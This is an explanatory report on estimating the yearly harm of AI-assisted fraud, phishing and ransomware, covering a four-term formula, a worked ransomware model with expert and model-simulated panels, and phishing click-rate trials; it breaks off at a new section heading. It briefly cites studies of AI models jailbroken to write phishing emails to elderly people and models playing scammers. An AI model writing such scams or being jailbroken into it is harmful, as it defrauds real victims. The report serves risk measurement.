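# Estimating the total harm from AI-assisted attacks: success rates, volume and victim pools

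## What an estimate of aggregate harm is made of

Aggregate harm is the total loss that attacks of a given kind cause over a period, usually a year, across all attackers and victims. These attacks are mostly crimes for money: fraud, phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or payments) and ransomware (software that locks an organisation's files until it pays). AI systems can now write the messages, hold the conversations and produce much of the code that such crimes need, and governments and AI companies want to know how much damage that adds. The loss from a single attack is a poor guide to the total. A fraud that takes $100 from one target in a thousand takes an average of 10 cents per message, but a billion such messages in a year would take $100 million. Analysts therefore build the total from its parts.

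### The terms, in one everyday scam

Someone advertises a nearly new washing machine on an online marketplace, free to anyone who pays a $150 delivery charge in advance, but the machine does not exist. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026), a study of whether AI models will run such a scam, points out that "only pay shipping" frauds are old.

The person or group behind the listing is the *operator* (called an "actor" in some papers). One conversation with one would-be buyer is an *attempt*. Fifty listings posted over a weekend, with all the conversations they draw, form a *campaign*. A campaign contains many attempts, so confusing the two units will make an estimate wrong by a large factor.

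The *success rate* is the probability that one attempt reaches its harmful end, which here means a payment. Suppose 40% of the people who make contact reply to the operator's first message, a quarter of those go on to ask how to pay, and a fifth of those send the money. The success rate is 0.40 × 0.25 × 0.20, or 2%. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does the same for cyber attacks, multiplying the probabilities of the required steps, each conditional on the earlier steps succeeding. Using the reply rate as the success rate would overstate the harm of this scam twentyfold.

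The *victim pool* is everyone the attack can reach who could fall for it. In this example, that means marketplace users who want a washing machine, would pay a stranger in advance and haven't fallen for this kind of scam before. *Loss per success* is the average amount a victim loses when an attempt succeeds, $150 here, plus the cost of repairing the damage if the estimate includes it.

The *baseline* is the harm we would expect if operators had no useful AI. *Uplift* is the change AI causes from that baseline, either in one term of the estimate or in the total.

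### The formula, and what modest gains do to it

For one type of attack:

yearly harm = operators × attempts per operator per year × success rate × loss per success

The analyst does this for each type of attack separately, because losses differ so much between types, and then adds up the results. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, 2026) cites average losses above £10,000 for CEO fraud, in which an impostor poses as a company's chief to order a payment. Averaging those losses with losses from washing machine fraud would produce a figure that is not typical of either.

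The formula does not include the victim pool, which limits harm because operators can increase their attempts only while there are people left to target.

Anterola and colleagues multiply three terms instead of the four above: yearly attack volume, probability of success and harm per success. Their volume term combines operators and attempts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) keep these separate in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* because AI can raise volume both by drawing in people who would not otherwise have attacked and by letting existing attackers work faster.

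In an invented case, 1,000 operators run the washing-machine scam without AI. AI then raises each term by half: newcomers who could not write the local language well enough join in, software answers several buyers at once, the replies become more convincing, and some victims pay a further "insurance fee" after the first charge.

| Term | Baseline | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | 1,000 | 1,500 |
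| Attempts per operator per year | 400 | 600 |
| Success rate | 2% | 3% |
| Loss per success | $150 | $225 |
| Yearly harm | $1.2 million | about $6.1 million |

The total grows about fivefold, because each of the four terms grows by a factor of 1.5, and 1.5⁴ is 5.06. Any one of these gains alone would have added $0.6 million, so separately they account for $2.4 million of the extra $4.9 million. The rest, slightly more than half, exists only because the gains occur together. The newcomers also make more attempts, those attempts succeed more often, and each success causes a larger loss. No single term looks alarming, and even a perfect measurement of the success rate would show only a rise from 2% to 3%.

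In practice, AI may raise some terms more than others, and some not at all. In their central calculations for cyber attacks, Anterola and colleagues assume that AI raises volume and, for some kinds of attack, the success rate, but they hold harm per success fixed. There is some evidence, however, that uplift comes from several terms at once. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) found across nine models of cyber attacks that all four terms contributed and no single term played the key role.

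A yearly total also differs from the measure used in some laws. California's SB-53, a law on the most capable AI models, defines catastrophic risks as those involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and Anterola and colleagues note that the damage must come from a single incident. The washing-machine scam could grow a thousandfold, to $6 billion a year, without any one incident costing more than a few hundred dollars.

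### Working with numbers nobody knows exactly

The formula gives an *expected value*, which is the average outcome if the same year could run many times over. For a mass scam, the actual outcome is usually close to that average. With 400,000 separate attempts and a true success rate of 2%, the number of payments would typically land within about 90 of 8,000. For rare and very large attacks, the expected value hides how unevenly the harm is spread over time. The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), illustrates this with two kinds of accident. One happens every year and kills one person, and the other happens once in 10,000 years and kills 10,000. Both have an expected toll of one death a year, but the study observed that the public tolerates the second kind much less.

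The main uncertainty in the scam estimate is in its inputs, such as whether the success rate is 2% or 0.5%. Analysts commonly express this uncertainty as a range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Under The Open Group's *Risk Analysis (O-RA)*, an industry standard for information security, the analyst should believe that the true value has at most a one-in-twenty chance of falling below the range and at most a one-in-twenty chance of falling above it. To check this, the standard has the analyst imagine choosing between two bets that each pay $1,000. The first pays if the true value lies inside the range, and the second pays if a wheel that is nine-tenths black stops on black. An analyst who prefers the wheel has made the range too narrow. A convenient measure of a range's width is its *spread*, the 95th percentile divided by the 5th. For example, a range of 300 to 3,000 operators has a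 spread of 10.

Where records are thin, the ranges come from *expert elicitation*, a structured way of collecting estimates from people who know the field. In the procedure that Murray and colleagues use, each expert first estimates alone. The experts then discuss their differences and revise their estimates, and the organisers combine the revised estimates. For every quantity, each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the true value lies within that range.

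*Monte Carlo simulation* turns the separate ranges into a range for the total. A computer draws one value for each term at random from its range and multiplies them. One draw might give 700 operators, 650 attempts each, a 1.1% success rate and a $180 loss, for about $0.9 million. The next might give 1,600 operators, 500 attempts, 2.6% and $140, for about $2.9 million. After 10,000 draws the analyst sorts the totals and reads off the 500th and the 9,500th as the 5th and 95th percentiles. This method usually treats the terms as independent, a simplification that Murray and colleagues acknowledge.

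The Open Group uses Shakespeare's plays to show why splitting up a total helps even when every part is uncertain. Someone with no idea how many plays he wrote can still guess that a playwright of the time worked for 10 to 30 years and wrote one to three plays a year, which gives 10 to 90 plays. The range is wide, but it contains the true number, and the guesser can see what to look up next, such as Shakespeare's age at death, which would narrow the estimate of his working years.

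### Nuclear reactors and company computers

The method developed mainly from two earlier ones. The older is probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates both how likely accidents are and how bad they would be. It was first used at full scale in the *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400).

The study describes risk as frequency times magnitude, using car accidents as the example. The United States had about 15 million car accidents in 1971, and roughly one in 300 killed someone, or about 50,000 deaths that year. The scam follows the same pattern, in which a small chance of harm per event still produces a large total because there are so many events.

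For cars, both numbers come from the historical record. But no commercial reactor in the country had ever melted down, so the team, led by the nuclear engineer Norman Rasmussen, calculated the odds of a meltdown from the failure rates of individual parts, which fail more often. In the same way, the chance of a fair coin landing heads fifty times in a row (about one in 10<sup>15</sup>) can be calculated from the chance of a single head, even though nobody has seen it happen. The team took care to account for failures with a common cause, because ignoring them makes a meltdown look far too unlikely.

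Some people doubted this could work. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, from the American Nuclear Society, quotes a government adviser who found Rasmussen's plan persuasive but still wondered, "Do we dare undertake such a study". The doubts had some basis. Thomas Wellock, the NRC's historian, recounts in a short piece also titled *The Reactor Safety Study* that an outside review praised the method but called some of the calculations "indefensible". The reviewers objected above all to a summary that gave tiny probabilities without their uncertainty, and the NRC disowned that summary. Two months later, in 1979, the Three Mile Island plant had an accident that involved a small loss of coolant and mistakes by staff. The study had identified both as significant contributors to the risk of a meltdown, so its account of what could go wrong held up better than its estimates of how often that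 would happen.

The team could not fully cover sabotage because "no convincing way could be found to estimate the probability" of it, and this gap matters more for crime than it did for reactors. A valve's failure rate doesn't depend on whether anyone profits from the failure, but attackers choose whether to attack and may choose differently when attacking becomes cheaper. Common fraud is easier to handle than sabotage in one respect, since it happens often enough to leave statistics. However, those statistics predate the latest AI tools, so they are more useful for estimating the baseline than the uplift.

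The second ancestor comes from information security, where companies wanted to express the danger to their computers in money. The best-known scheme is FAIR, short for Factor Analysis of Information Risk. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)* defines risk in this scheme as the probable frequency and probable magnitude of future loss. Multiplying the number of attacks in a year by the fraction that succeed gives the number of loss events, each of which has a cost. Authors use different terms, but the parts correspond closely.

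| Term | Murray and colleagues | Anterola and colleagues | The Open Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | Number of threat actors | Part of attack volume | Part of threat event frequency |
| Attempts per operator | Attempts per actor per year | Part of attack volume | Part of threat event frequency |
| Success rate | Probability of success | Probability of success | Vulnerability |
| Loss per success | Damage per successful attack | Harm per successful event | Loss magnitude |

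FAIR partly accounts for attackers' choices by making the chance that an attacker acts depend on the value they see in the attack, the effort they expect and the risk of getting caught. AI could plausibly change all three. But FAIR counts losses from the standpoint of the organisation that owns the threatened asset. If a marketplace improves its filters and the scammers move to a rival site, the first marketplace's risk falls, but aggregate harm may not. A company's FAIR estimate therefore cannot simply be used as an estimate of harm to society.

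### What a test of an AI system supplies

AI companies and government institutes test what AI systems can do. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that the results should not be read as measurements of risk. An evaluator identifies a hazard by choosing a capability to test, then learns from the test part of what determines how often the harm will occur. The test doesn't show whether criminals will adopt the tool or how much damage will follow if they do.

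Their example is phishing. Language models wrote good phishing emails early on, yet the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. Another group's count dropped suddenly that spring, which the group attributed to the closure of a service offering free web domains. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably not the main obstacle for phishers, though they allow that criminals may have been slow to adopt the tools. Under either explanation, tests that correctly showed models could write good phishing emails gave little indication of the total harm.

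Tests also differ in how closely they measure a term in the formula. Mai's framework scores how useful and actionable a model's answers are to someone planning a fraud, so it measures help to the operator before any victim is involved. As *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes them, human uplift trials compare how well people with a model and people without one do a task. *I Do Intend to Deliver* comes closest to measuring a success rate, because it scores each conversation by what happened to the victim's money, but the same model plays both scammer and victim.

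So a good test mainly provides evidence about the success rate, and often about only one step of it. Where measurements are missing, Murray and colleagues use expert judgement, asking what a given test score would imply for the other terms. Anterola and colleagues state that the attack volumes and success probabilities in their cyber calculation are their own illustrative starting assumptions. In the washing-machine case, a flawless test would establish the rise from 2% to 3% but leave the other three rows of the table blank. What can fill those rows, and how wide would the range for the total then be?

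## A worked model of ransomware against mid-sized firms

Researchers led by SaferAI, a non-profit that works on managing AI risks, have filled in all four rows for nine kinds of cyber attack. For one of them, ransomware against mid-sized firms, Murray and colleagues also published their baseline calculation, with the source or guess behind each number. Readers can therefore trace one total from start to finish and see which parts come from records and which from judgement.

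### Choosing nine scenarios

Cybercrime takes too many forms to model one by one, so the team looked for a small set of representative attacks. They described each candidate by its attacker, target and method, and classified attackers on a five-step scale from the American research institute RAND. The scale runs from amateur hackers to the best-resourced operations of leading states. The team favoured attacks with a long record and dropped near-duplicates, unrealistic pairings such as a hobbyist attacking a power grid, and attacks where they expected AI to make hardly any difference.

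| Scenario | Attacker | Expected harm with the AI of October 2025, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing to redirect invoice payments | Amateur | Higher, by the most |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher |
| Phishing to steal and resell access | One to three people | Higher |
| Flooding a company's servers with traffic | Crime syndicate | Higher |
| Ransomware, mid-sized firm | Gang of about ten | Higher |
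| Ransomware, large firm | Gang of about ten | Lower |
| Sabotage of a regional power supplier | Highly capable institution | Higher |
| Sabotage of a large power supplier | Highly capable institution | Higher |
| Espionage against a defence contractor | Top state unit | Lower |

The team picked attacks they expected AI to help with, so seven rises out of nine do not mean that AI worsens seven-ninths of cybercrime. They also kept narrowing the scenarios to get more accurate numbers, so covering most cybercrime this way would take many more models.

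In the ransomware scenario, a gang of about ten people with roughly $1 million in resources rents its ransomware from a larger criminal group. The gang uses unpatched, internet-facing software to break into firms with 75 to 250 employees and $10 million to $50 million in revenue. It copies a firm's files before locking them, so it can demand money both to unlock them and to not publish them. An attempt begins when the gang first tries to break into a firm. Scanning the internet for vulnerable firms is part of the campaign and does not count as an attempt.

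### A chain of stages that must all succeed

To estimate the success rate, Murray and colleagues split the attack into stages based on the 14 attacker objectives in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do. They kept a stage only if failing at it would end the attack and they had not already counted it elsewhere. For each remaining stage, they estimated the chance of success without AI.

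| Stage | Most likely value | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the attack (two stages) | 100% | 100% |
| Entering the network | 60% | 25–90% |
| Running the gang's software | 50% | 20–90% |
| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 25–90% |
| Finding the valuable systems | 85% | 70–95% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 50–80% |
| Gathering data | 90% | 75–95% |
| Keeping control from outside | 90% | 80–100% |
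| Copying the data out | 85% | 70–90% |
| Locking the files | 80% | 60–90% |

Multiplying the most likely values gives 6.4%. Each percentage is the chance that a gang succeeds at that stage, given that it succeeded at the stage before. In general, multiplying chances requires conditioning each one on all the earlier stages, but a gang that fails at any stage is out, so success at one stage implies success at all those before it. An expert therefore only has to assume success at the previous stage when estimating each chance. The preparatory stages are set at 100% because a gang that cannot prepare never makes an attempt, so its failure reduces the number of attempts rather than the success rate.

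Small gains at many stages combine into a large gain in the overall success rate. If AI raised each of the nine uncertain stages by a tenth of its value (from 60% to 66%, for example), the overall rate would more than double, to about 15%. An AI system that made running the gang's software certain to succeed would double the overall rate, and perfecting any other single stage would raise it less. So if a test shows that an AI system has mastered one stage of an attack, that mastery alone could at most double the overall success rate in this model.

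The team also treats every stage as either a success or a failure, and assumes that the 94% of attempts that fail cost their victims nothing. In practice, a gang that locks half the files, or that defenders remove after a week, can still cause large losses.

### The baseline sum and two checks on it

An attack counts as a success here if the gang copies and locks the firm's files, whether or not the firm pays. The model counts any ransom as part of the loss. Murray and colleagues assume that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000, or $165,000 per success, and that recovery costs $650,000, including downtime and staff time. The loss per success is therefore $815,000, of which about four-fifths is recovery costs that bring the gang no money.

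They arrive at ten gangs by applying a series of assumed shares to some 700 ransomware affiliates, and at 200 attempts per gang as a compromise between three estimates of 150, 350 and 400. The yearly harm without AI is then

10 operators × 200 attempts × 6.4% × about $0.8 million = about $102 million.

This estimate multiplies the most likely values together once, without a simulation. The evidence for those values is uneven because attackers rarely publish anything about failed attacks and many victims don't disclose theirs. One cybersecurity expert reviewed the baseline, but the team acknowledges that a reviewer who starts from finished numbers may stay too close to them. The baseline is also not entirely free of AI. Most of its statistics come from the two or three years before the study, but the recovery cost comes from a 2025 survey by the security firm Sophos, and some criminals were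 already using AI by then.

The team compared the result with two outside figures, starting with the gang's income. At 200 attempts a year, each gang succeeds about 13 times, and about four of those victims pay. That brings in $2.1 million, or $210,000 for each of the ten members. The ransomware supplier takes around 20% of the ransoms, and after other costs each member keeps perhaps $150,000. This is five times the $30,000 the team assumes a Russian security professional earns, but much less than was taken by one convicted criminal, who extorted $1.9 million over three years using the ransomware service LockBit.

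The second comparison is with ransom payments worldwide. The ten gangs have 100 members and together collect about $20 million a year. The team assumes that roughly 3,000 people, 30 times as many, work as ransomware affiliates. If they all earn about the same, ransom payments total some $600 million a year. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, put the actual total for 2024 at $813 million.

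These comparisons support the estimate of ransom income per criminal, but they don't test the rest of the sum. The number of gangs, which is among the least certain terms with a range from 1 to 40, cancels out of the second comparison. With 40 gangs instead of ten, their combined income and their share of the 3,000 people would both be four times as large, so the figure for the whole trade would still be $600 million. Neither comparison involves recovery costs, which make up most of the harm.

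### From a benchmark score to a number of gangs

To add AI to the model, Murray and colleagues needed a way to turn test results into values for each term. They chose two of two dozen sets of cybersecurity tests. Cybench has about 40 exercises from hacking competitions, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them. Many of the other tests were multiple-choice or used a language model to mark the answers.

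The team then linked each term to one of the two benchmarks. They used BountyBench to estimate the number of gangs, the number of attempts and the early stages of the attack, and Cybench to estimate the spread through the network, the locking of files, the ransom and the recovery cost. For each link, experts answered a question such as "If criminals had unrestricted use of an AI system, and this was the hardest BountyBench task it could do, how many gangs would there be?"

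Some of these links are weak. The team ties ransom size to Cybench because some Cybench exercises involve cryptography, and stronger encryption might give the gang more leverage. But they concede that ransom size probably has little to do with either benchmark. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive or persuade people.

AI systems also do not solve tasks in order of difficulty, so it is not obvious which task is the hardest a system can do. The best BountyBench result the team knew of came from an OpenAI agent that had detected five of the flaws. In the team's ranking of 47 tasks from easiest to hardest, these were numbers 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41, which add up to 113. The team matched this total to a run of the easiest tasks. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would exceed 113, so the team treated the agent as able to do the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder. The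 agent had actually solved only two of those 14, along with three much harder ones. For Cybench, the team used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had solved about 20 of 37 exercises, and credited it with roughly the easier half of the full set.

In the study, "state of the art" means the best scores the team knew of in October 2025, when it ran its latest simulations. The BountyBench score was already out of date by then, because it came from the benchmark's original paper and the public ranking did not yet include newer models. AI systems have improved a great deal in the 14 months since. The study also includes a "saturated" setting, with an imagined AI system that can reliably do every task in both benchmarks, and this may well be closer to the AI systems of late 2026.

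### Nine experts and their simulated counterparts

The team got its estimates for the ransomware scenario from human experts in cybersecurity. It approached 43, and nine took part. Each expert estimated ten quantities at five levels of AI ability, about 50 estimates in all, and gave a range and reasons for each. To keep the number that low, the team did not ask about stages that succeed at least 85% of the time without AI. The experts answered twice. Between the two rounds, people with a strong record in forecasting led an online workshop.

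In the workshop, the experts explained why their answers differed. On the number of gangs, some argued that people stay out of ransomware because of barriers other than technical skill, such as the one-bitcoin deposit that LockBit asked of new affiliates. Others thought newcomers could do without services like LockBit by reusing old ransomware code that is publicly available. The reply was that victims pay gangs with a reputation they have reason to fear, which newcomers lack. On the number of attempts, the experts expected AI to speed up the slow technical work, but some doubted that gangs would want to attack much more often, since that attracts attention.

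Some of the experts' sharpest disagreements were about whether victims would pay more readily. An AI system that is good at hacking might also be good at negotiating. Some experts thought this less likely than it used to be, because developers now train models heavily on technical problems, which can improve their coding without improving their writing. Others pointed out that firms often decide whether to pay based on company policy, regardless of who negotiates for the gang.

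The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs or the size of the loss, than about probabilities, and their estimates of quantities spread further apart as the imagined AI system became more capable. Murray and colleagues note that this may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of gangs has no such limit. With nine experts, individual mistakes also matter. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its baseline value, apparently without considering the baseline.

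The nine scenarios together needed thousands of estimates, so for the other eight the team had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different specialists, including a threat analyst and a malware researcher. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

The team also ran this simulated panel on the ransomware scenario to compare it with the human one. The two panels agreed well on probabilities, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The simulated estimates of quantities were often lower, by as much as 70%. These gaps multiply because three of the formula's four terms are quantities, so halving all three would reduce the total to one-eighth. The human experts' estimates of the increase in total harm were up to ten or more times the simulated ones. If the human estimates are more accurate, the results for the other eight scenarios are probably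 too low as well, a possibility the team acknowledges.

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with two other language models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. These agreed with the human experts on most quantities. One persistent gap turned out to come from an ambiguous question, which left unclear what the estimate should take as given. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded it, the estimates became consistent. Some of the distance between human and simulated experts may therefore come from their having answered different questions. (Fritz is also one of the authors of the SaferAI study, so this is not a fully independent check.)

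Lorenz and Fritz also had simulated panels predict something with a known answer, the scores of AI agents on three hacking benchmarks. For the same two models, the predictions correlated closely with the real scores (0.91 to 0.98). The predicted ranges were less reliable, containing the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Predicting a benchmark score is also easier than predicting how many criminals will take up ransomware, since the panels could see how other agents had done on the same benchmark.

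### What the simulation found

Murray and colleagues fitted a curve to each estimate and combined the curves by Monte Carlo simulation. They took all the values in each draw from a single expert, because an expert who expects many new gangs may also expect them to succeed more often, and mixing experts' answers would lose that link. For ransomware with the AI available in October 2025, 100,000 draws from the simulated panel gave annual totals of about $9 million at the 5th percentile and $1.7 billion at the 95th.

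To make the terms easier to compare, we multiply the simulated panel's most likely values as we did for the baseline, but this time without rounding the loss to $0.8 million.

| Term | Baseline | AI of October 2025 | AI that can do every task in both benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per operator per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Success rate | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
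| Loss per success | $0.82 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Yearly harm | about $104 million | about $260 million | about $600 million |

By this rough calculation, AI at the level of October 2025 multiplies the harm by 2.5, and AI that has mastered both benchmarks multiplies it by nearly six. Most of the first increase comes from a higher success rate, and the number of attempts hardly changes.

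The team measured these contributions across all nine scenarios using Shapley values, which divide a joint result among its causes. Because the terms multiply, they compared the logarithms of the increases, which add up. For example, if the number of operators quadruples and the success rate doubles, harm rises eightfold, or three doublings. The increase in operators accounts for two of those doublings, so it gets two-thirds of the credit.

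No term contributed most to the increase in every scenario, and one that accounted for most of it in one scenario could matter little in another, or even fall. The only consistent result was that attempts per operator were never the largest driver. In their written reasons, the simulated experts mentioned that more attacks would bring a greater risk of getting caught and require extra infrastructure. The human experts had also mentioned the risk of getting caught. However, the simulated panel tends to give low figures for quantities, so it may also understate how much AI raises the number of attempts.

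Two pairs of scenarios in the study differ mainly in the size of the target, to test whether AI helps attackers move up to larger, better-defended victims. There was little sign of this for ransomware, where the estimated number of gangs attacking smaller firms grew while the number attacking large firms barely changed. The evidence for power suppliers was mixed. The number of attackers targeting large suppliers rose relative to the number targeting small ones, but successful attacks on large suppliers increased by less than those on small ones.

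Amateur phishing showed the largest increase in harm with the AI of October 2025. The simulated experts explained that AI could already write personalised emails and research their recipients. Neither benchmark tests these abilities, so this result is one of the least supported by the study's own test data and depends heavily on the language model's existing assumptions about AI and phishing. As described earlier, Lukošiūtė and Swanda doubted that writing the emails was the main obstacle for phishers.

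### Why two scenarios fell

For espionage and for ransomware against large firms, expected harm with the AI of October 2025 came out below the baseline. One of the two reasons Murray and colleagues give is that the simulated experts thought the AI tools of the time could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. The experts also acknowledged that a top state unit could probably limit such problems, which makes this a weak reason for expecting less harm.

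The other reason is an artefact of the method. The simulated experts saw the baseline ranges but often answered with much narrower and more symmetrical ones. This lowers the average even when the most likely value goes up. For quantities, the team fitted a curve whose average is

(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline number of attackers in some group has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 60, which gives an average of 16.8. A simulated expert who thinks AI will bring in one more attacker answers with a most likely value of 11 but a range of only 6 to 18. The narrower range lowers the average by a third, to 11.3, even though the expert predicted a small increase.

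The same effect lowered individual terms in three other scenarios, but other terms increased enough to raise the totals. The totals probably rose less than they would have if the simulated experts had kept the baseline's long upper tail.

### How far to use the numbers

Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. They consider the results better suited to judging directions and priorities, such as which attacks AI is likely to make worse. Even a ranking of scenarios needs care, because the simulated panel was least reliable on quantities. A scenario in which AI mainly brings in more attackers may therefore rank too low compared with one in which it mainly raises the success rate. There is also a dispute over whether experts would do better to estimate the total directly.

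In their paper on the method, Murray and colleagues argue that one advantage of numerical estimates is that they can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times the damage and yearly losses do not change, the model needs revising. Such a test would be hard to carry out for a scenario as narrow as this one. In the table above, even AI that has mastered both benchmarks raises yearly ransoms only from about $21 million for ten gangs to about $116 million for 18. The extra $95 million is about 12% of what victims worldwide paid in 2024, and total ransom payments can change by more than that from one year to the next for reasons unrelated to AI.

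## Measuring how often an AI-assisted attempt succeeds

In the ransomware model, experts had to estimate what a benchmark score implied for the success rate. Researchers can measure the success of fraud more directly by sending people a harmless imitation of an attack and counting how many fall for it. They have done this with emails, week-long chats and appeals for donations. None of these trials ends in a theft, so the meaning of each success rate depends on the stage at which the researchers stopped counting.

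### The funnel from message to money

A fraud that starts with a message loses potential victims at every stage, in a sequence marketers call a funnel. The message has to get past mail servers and spam filters, and the target has to read it. Then the target must click a link or, in a slower fraud, come to trust the sender. The operator then asks for something, such as a password or a payment, and even if the target agrees to pay, a bank may block the transfer.

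Suppose an operator sends 100,000 fake notices about an undelivered parcel, each linking to a page that asks for card details. All the numbers here are invented.

| Stage | People left | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Message sent | 100,000 | |
| Message delivered to the inbox | 40,000 | 40% |
| Message read | 10,000 | 25% |
| Link clicked | 500 | 5% |
| Card details entered | 50 | 10% |
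| Money lost | 20 | 40% |

The success rate is 0.02%, or one in 5,000. The click rate is 0.5%, 1.25% or 5%, depending on whether we divide the 500 clicks by the messages sent, delivered or read. Using the click rate as the success rate would overstate the harm by a factor of 25, 63 or 250.

A fixed correction factor would not solve this, because the share of people who complete the later stages depends on the message. If the operator rewrites the notice to promise a prize, the click rate might double, from 500 clicks to 1,000. But if the extra 500 visitors all leave when they see the card form, the harm stays the same.

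Operators may even prefer fewer clicks. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite an argument by the security researcher Cormac Herley that scammers deliberately make their emails easy to see through, so that only the most susceptible people answer. When scammers have to talk to everyone who responds themselves, a more convincing email can take up their time with people who will never pay. This argument is weaker if software can hold the conversations at almost no cost.

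### A funnel measured to the end in 2008

In the spring of 2008, researchers measured a real spam funnel from the first email to the attempted purchase. They infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its emails to point to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. One campaign advertised an online pharmacy, and another told people they had received an electronic postcard and needed to install a program to see it.

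| | Pharmacy | Postcard |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 348 million | 84 million |
| Accepted by mail servers (estimate) | 24% | 25% |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 (1 in 33,000 emails) | 3,827 (1 in 22,000) |
| Purchases attempted or programs run | 28 (1 in 12 million) | 316 (1 in 265,000) |

The postcards drew 1.5 times as many visits per email sent as the pharmacy spam, but 47 times as many successes. About one in 12 visitors from the postcards ran the program, while only one in 376 visitors from the pharmacy spam tried to buy something. The 28 pharmacy sales were attempted purchases, because the copied shop showed an error message at the checkout.

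Each pharmacy email had its own identifier in the link. More than half of the identifiers recorded at the site came from automated visitors, such as security companies' scanners, so counting them all would have more than doubled the number of emails that people seemed to have clicked.

A low success rate is hard to measure precisely, even with 348 million emails, because precision depends on the number of successes, and this campaign produced only 28 sales. By chance alone, the same campaign could plausibly have produced anywhere from 19 to 40, so the true rate could be anywhere from one in 19 million to one in 9 million. A trial with a hundred people would almost certainly have recorded no sales. Trials of AI-written messages therefore concentrate on earlier stages, where successes are common enough to count.

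### Emails and clicks

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) tested spear phishing, which is phishing tailored to its target. The researchers recruited 101 people around universities by offering a $5 gift card or donation, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They randomly divided the participants into four groups of about 25 and sent each group a different kind of email. The click rate was 12% for an ordinary phishing email and 54% for an email written by human experts. It was also 54% for personal messages that an AI system wrote after looking up each person online, and 56% when a person could correct the system's messages before they were sent.

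*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a far larger trial, run on 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its phishing training. An AI system wrote personalized emails using whatever a web search for the employee's address turned up. A senior researcher wrote another 100 by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The remaining employees received a generic email, written by either a person or AI.

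The table gives a 95% Wilson interval for each rate, a standard choice for small samples. These intervals cover only chance variation in who was in each group and who clicked, not uncertainty about whether the trial resembles a real attack. The counts for the 2024 trial are approximate because the paper gives only percentages.

| Trial and type of email | Clicks | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
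| Heiding and colleagues: ordinary phishing | about 3 of 25 | 12% | 4–30% |
| Heiding and colleagues: human experts | about 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Heiding and colleagues: AI | about 14 of 26 | 54% | 35–71% |
| Heiding and colleagues: AI with human corrections | about 14 of 25 | 56% | 37–73% |
| Czybik and colleagues: generic, by a person | 79 of 1,918 | 4.1% | 3.3–5.1% |
| Czybik and colleagues: generic, by AI | 65 of 1,735 | 3.7% | 3.0–4.7% |
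| Czybik and colleagues: personal, by AI | 330 of 3,177 | 10.4% | 9.4–11.5% |
| Czybik and colleagues: personal, by a person | 24 of 99 | 24.2% | 17–34% |

Heiding and colleagues conclude that AI performed on par with human experts, but the groups were so small that the true gap could be as large as 27 percentage points in either direction. The experts also wrote one email for their whole group, while the AI system wrote to each person individually, so the trial did not test AI against a person who researches every target. The AI emails did outperform ordinary phishing, drawing 4.5 times as many clicks, but the size of that advantage is uncertain, with an interval from about 1.5 to 14.

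The larger trial did include a person who researched every target, and that person's emails drew more than twice as many clicks as the AI's. The trial's headline result is that AI personalisation almost tripled the click rate compared with generic emails. That comparison is partly between different groups of staff, because all the personalised emails went to staff with some public information online, while most of the generic emails went to staff with none.

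Czybik and colleagues also sent generic emails to about 600 employees who did have public information, and about 6% of those who received one clicked. Among comparable people, AI personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 (interval roughly 1.3 to 2.5). Using the headline factor of 2.7 would overstate the uplift by about half.

More personal information did not make the AI system's emails more effective. Staff with the longest profiles clicked on 6% of its personalized emails, compared with 12–13% for everyone else. The researchers found that the models kept fewer concrete details when they had more material.

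Whether AI raises the success rate depends on what the operator did before. Someone who used to send generic emails gains from personalisation. If someone who used to write careful emails by hand switched to AI, their click rate would fall from 24% to 10% in this trial, but they would get more clicks in total once they sent more than 2.3 times as many emails, so the harm can rise even when the success rate falls.

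In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (2025), 108 older volunteers from two Californian organisations each received one to three AI-written emails. According to Mai, the emails deceived 11% of them (interval 6% to 18%), or about 12 people. This is a rate per person. If everyone had received two emails and nobody had clicked twice, the rate per attempt would be about half as high.

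### Conversations that end in a request

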